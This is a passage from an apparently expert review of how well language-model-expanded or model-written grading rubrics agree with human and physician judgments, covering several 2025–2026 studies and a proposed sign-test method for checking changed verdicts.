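| What the model saw | The criterion, disputed answers and graders' reasons | The original rubric | One criterion |
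| What it could add | Clearer wording; the researchers attached some examples | Clearer wording | Facts, definitions, examples, boundaries and "missing" information |
| How much it changed | 23 of 75 criteria | The whole rubric | Every criterion, to about 100 words |
| Agreement with people | No detectable change | No detectable change | Down 15 to 22 points |

The obvious difference between the studies is whether the rewrite could add content. Han and Kim draw the same contrast, describing their rewrite as a single pass under a rule against new constructs, not an expansion with invented detail. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the studies used different tasks and graders. The grader in the ResearchRubrics test also appears to have been Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and newer models might expand criteria more carefully or apply long ones better.

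The rule against new constructs also has a drawback. An editor following it can reword "seek emergency care", but might not add that the answer must say "now", since the original never mentions timing. The rewrite had no detectable effect, good or bad. ProMedical's expansion prompt also invites additions, which makes it much closer to the ResearchRubrics prompt than to Han and Kim's, so the large loss with the ResearchRubrics prompt is the more relevant warning for anyone who copies ProMedical's.

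### RAND's comparison of five grader designs

Sharma and colleagues expanded single criteria, while Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model expands a whole scoring guide. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, their report from the research organisation RAND, used four tasks that human graders had already scored: school students' essays, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, long answers about biology, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did the automated grading.

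The simplest design gave the grader the existing rubric in one call. In metaprompting, a second model expanded that rubric with an expert persona, step-by-step decision rules, worked examples and instructions for edge cases. Another design checked each required item in a separate call, and a fourth broke the rubric into weighted subcriteria. The last used DSPy, software that searches for the instructions and examples that produce the lowest error on a practice set. A model had written most of that practice set.

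The measure was the average distance between the grader's score and the human score, as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. Each cell gives the range across the five models:

| Task | Existing rubric | Expanded by a model | Split into parts | Automatic prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.119–0.136 | 0.125–0.152 | 0.136–0.180 | 0.137–0.333 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098–0.146 | 0.436–0.524 | 0.196–0.387 | 0.116–0.469 |
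| Biology answers | 0.120–0.263 | 0.129–0.258 | 0.136–0.155 | 0.122–0.283 |
| DNA orders | 0.038–0.105 | 0.045–0.214 | 0.076–0.131 | 0.188–0.198 |

The expanded rubric produced a larger error than the existing one in 16 of the 20 pairings of a model with a task. It produced a smaller error in three, all by less than 0.01, and tied in one. Splitting the rubric helped only on the biology answers, where checking items one at a time cut the error for the three smaller models but not for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. Those differences were mostly within the margin of error.

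Dev and colleagues emphasize that the existing rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure compares it with weaker grading models, not with the expanded rubric, so it does not show how much worse the expanded rubric performed. The table is a better measure of this, with differences ranging from almost none on essays to very large on harmful requests.

On the harmful requests, four of the five models had almost exactly the same error, between 0.436 and 0.437. Dev and colleagues suggest that expansion may add noise, but noise is an unlikely explanation here because random mistakes would vary more between models. More likely, something in the expanded text or its required output format pushed different models towards the same wrong scores. An evaluator who checked only whether those models agreed might have trusted those scores.

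The expanded essay rubric printed in the report contains a logical fault. The grader rates five qualities, such as evidence and organization, from 1 to 6, then uses rules to convert the ratings into an overall score. An overall 4 requires at least a 4 on each of the first three qualities. An overall 3 requires at least a 3 on those qualities and at least one 2 elsewhere. An ordinary mediocre essay, rated 3 on every quality, therefore gets no overall score. It is too weak for a 4, lacks the 2 required for a 3, and doesn't fit the rules for a 1 or 2.

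The expansion also gives the lowest score to any essay under 50 words, a cutoff that isn't in the original rubric. Even so, the errors on essays rose only slightly. The graders probably used their own judgment of essay quality where the rules didn't work, so a low error doesn't show that the written rules are sound.

The automatic prompt search produced an even cruder mistake. The human graders had scored the essays from 1 to 6, but the optimized prompt printed in the report specifies a scale from 1 to 4, so a grader that follows it cannot give any essay a 5 or 6. Comparing the two prompts side by side would have quickly revealed the mismatch. For the four OpenAI models, the error rose from 0.119–0.134 to 0.202–0.333.

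These results are limited evidence about brief medical criteria. The existing essay rubric already describes each score in several lines, so an expansion had much less to add than it would for a criterion such as "tells the user to seek emergency care". The graders were also older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models. Still, it seems sensible to start, as they advise, with the rubric as written and to add complexity only when it measurably helps in the field concerned.

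### Rubrics written from scratch

A model that writes a whole rubric, rather than expanding an expert's, must also choose what to assess. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much that choice matters by having seven models pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, selected so that the worse answer often looked more polished. The models' accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 60.4% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and from 73.4% to 85.3% with rubrics written by people. The gap for each model was 22 to 28 points, and further rounds of refinement did not close it.

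In one pair, the user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3%. An expansion starts from criteria someone has already chosen, so the 22 to 28 points don't directly measure its accuracy. But they suggest that models are poor at guessing what an expert would insist on, which they also have to do when expanding a rubric.

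The results look more favourable to models in Shah and colleagues' study of 823 clinical encounters, mostly because clinicians agreed less with each other on later versions of the note-writing system. For those versions, a model's rubric agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. Kendall's tau between clinicians was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions and then fell, while tau between clinician and model never reached that range.

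Shah and colleagues attribute part of the change to improvement in the model's rubrics. Their own account makes this hard to accept, because the model wrote one rubric per case and the same rubrics were apparently used to score all seven versions, so only the notes changed. Canvas Medical, which makes the note-writing system, also funded the clinicians' work. The finding supports using generated rubrics, which cost about two cents each, to watch for changes in a system whose notes are already good. It gives much weaker support for using them to define what a good note is.

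### Testing an expansion on the verdicts it changes

A team can test whether its expanded criteria help by having experts grade only the answers whose verdict changes. For example, the team could have the same grader score 400 answers twice, once with the brief criteria and once with the expanded ones. If the pass-or-fail verdict changes on 30 answers, the experts only need to grade those 30. On the other 370, the two versions are either both right or both wrong, so those answers cannot affect which version is more accurate. At three minutes per answer, grading takes the experts an hour and a half instead of 20 hours.

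The experts should see the patient's message, the answer and the brief criterion, but not the expansion or either verdict. With only two possible verdicts, an expert must side with exactly one version each time. Suppose the expert agrees with the expanded version on 21 answers and with the brief version on 9. The expansion has corrected 21 verdicts and spoiled 9, a net gain of 12:

change in agreement with experts = (21 − 9) / 400 = 0.03

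Agreement with the expert rose by 3 percentage points, with 21 verdicts changing to match the expert's and 9 changing away from it. If the expansion had no effect on accuracy, changes towards and away from the expert would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.04 (two-sided sign test). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.3 to 5.7 points, so the expansion probably helps, though perhaps only a little.

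The number of changed verdicts matters more than the number of answers. If ten verdicts changed and split 7 to 3, the share moving towards the expert would still be 70%, but a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.34 by chance. A team that finds only ten changes needs more answers, preferably borderline ones, before it can conclude much.

Some verdicts will change even if the new wording has no effect, because a grader can judge the same answer differently from one run to the next. Han and Kim measured this on HealthBench with the original criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed its verdict between runs, but GPT-6 Luna gave different verdicts in 8.6% of comparisons. At that rate, about 34 of 400 verdicts would change with no rewording. These changes should split roughly evenly between moving toward and away from the experts' verdicts, so they are more likely to hide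 a real gain than to create a false one. Running each version of the criteria several times and taking the majority verdict removes most of them.

An expanded rubric can also be worse despite a net gain in agreement with experts. This would happen if the 21 corrections concerned polite wording and the 9 mistakes were passing replies that tell a patient with chest pain to wait. The team should count wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers separately, and check the results for each criterion that affects safety. They can also use the mistakes to identify which kind of drift has occurred, such as narrowing or an added requirement.

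The sign test assumes that the 30 answers are independent. If 15 of them are replies to the same patient, one misjudged threshold could explain all 15, and the p-value overstates the evidence. The changed answers are also likely to be borderline, so physicians may disagree about them, and it is worth having at least two physicians grade each one. An answer they disagree on shouldn't count in favor of either version, and the physicians need to settle the disagreement.

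### Errors that both versions share

The changed-verdict test shows which version agrees with the experts more often, but not how often either does. Suppose both versions give the wrong verdict on 50 of the 370 unchanged answers. The brief version is then wrong on 71 of the 400 (50 + 21) and the expanded one on 59 (50 + 9), so agreement with the experts rises from 82% to 85%. If both are wrong on 150 of the unchanged answers, agreement rises from 57% to 60%. In both cases, the experts would judge the same 30 changed answers and the test would show the same 3-point gain.

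The brief and expanded criteria are likely to produce the same errors whenever the brief one misleads the grader. If the physician wants frightened patients to see the emergency advice at once, but neither version specifies where it should appear, a grader using either version will pass a reply that mentions an ambulance only in its last line. Because the verdict doesn't change, no expert sees the reply.

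The team can estimate these errors from a random sample of the unchanged answers. Suppose it mixes 60 unchanged answers in with the 30 changed ones, which also stops the experts from guessing that every answer is disputed. If the experts reject the shared verdict on 6 of the 60, about 10% of the unchanged verdicts are wrong, or 37 of the 370. With a sample this small, the true number could be anywhere from about 17 to 75, but the estimate is still good enough to distinguish a mostly sound rubric from one that fails in the same way under either wording.

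### An empty answer and a written settlement

Some rubric flaws can be found without expert grading. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) describes a benchmark of 65 clinical questions based on recent systematic reviews. AI agents search the medical literature, and a grader scores their conclusions. Before using the rubrics, Gumus gave the grader every criterion with an empty answer. The benchmark awards points for good content and subtracts them for faults such as overclaiming, so an empty answer should meet none of the criteria.

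On the first run, the grader marked the empty answer as meeting the criterion for refusing to answer in 14 of 30 cases, because it counted a lack of text as a refusal. Gumus reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal in the text, and all 745 criteria then passed the check. But when agents later reached their message limit and left an unfinished line, the grader still wrongly marked some of them as deflecting the question, nine times in all. Half-finished answers would have been a harder test than empty ones.

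Grading an empty answer takes almost no effort and works as a check on any expanded rubric, but the expected verdict depends on how the criterion is worded. An empty answer should fail "tells the user to call an ambulance" and pass "avoids assuring the user that the pain is muscular". If it passes the first criterion, the expansion or the verdict labels need attention.

Comparing graders revealed an ambiguity that the empty answer could not. One of the benchmark's criteria penalizes an answer for citing an irrelevant source, without specifying whether an indirectly relevant source counts as irrelevant. Across 169 answers, the main grader applied this penalty to 1%, a second grader to 43%, and a third to 5%. A majority vote would favour the lenient reading, but physicians might prefer the strict one. Gumus leaves the question to them.

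In the planned review, each physician will independently mark every criterion as keep, edit, delete or unsure. The physicians will resolve any disagreements in writing before Gumus freezes the rubric. If a physician leaves a comment instead of new wording, Gumus will draft the wording and the physician must confirm it. A log will record every decision. This gives the editor information that Han and Kim's editor lacked, and lets later readers see which distinctions came from physicians and which from the person drafting the text.

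Physicians will then grade 52 answers without knowing which model wrote them or what verdicts the automated graders gave. Gumus fixed the sample and the analysis in advance, so nobody can choose convenient answers afterwards. By 27 November 2026, the review of the rubrics had begun, but no physician had graded an answer. As in ProMedical's tests, the physicians will see the final criteria while grading. High agreement would therefore not show that the criteria match their own judgment unless they also judged some answers before reading the criteria.
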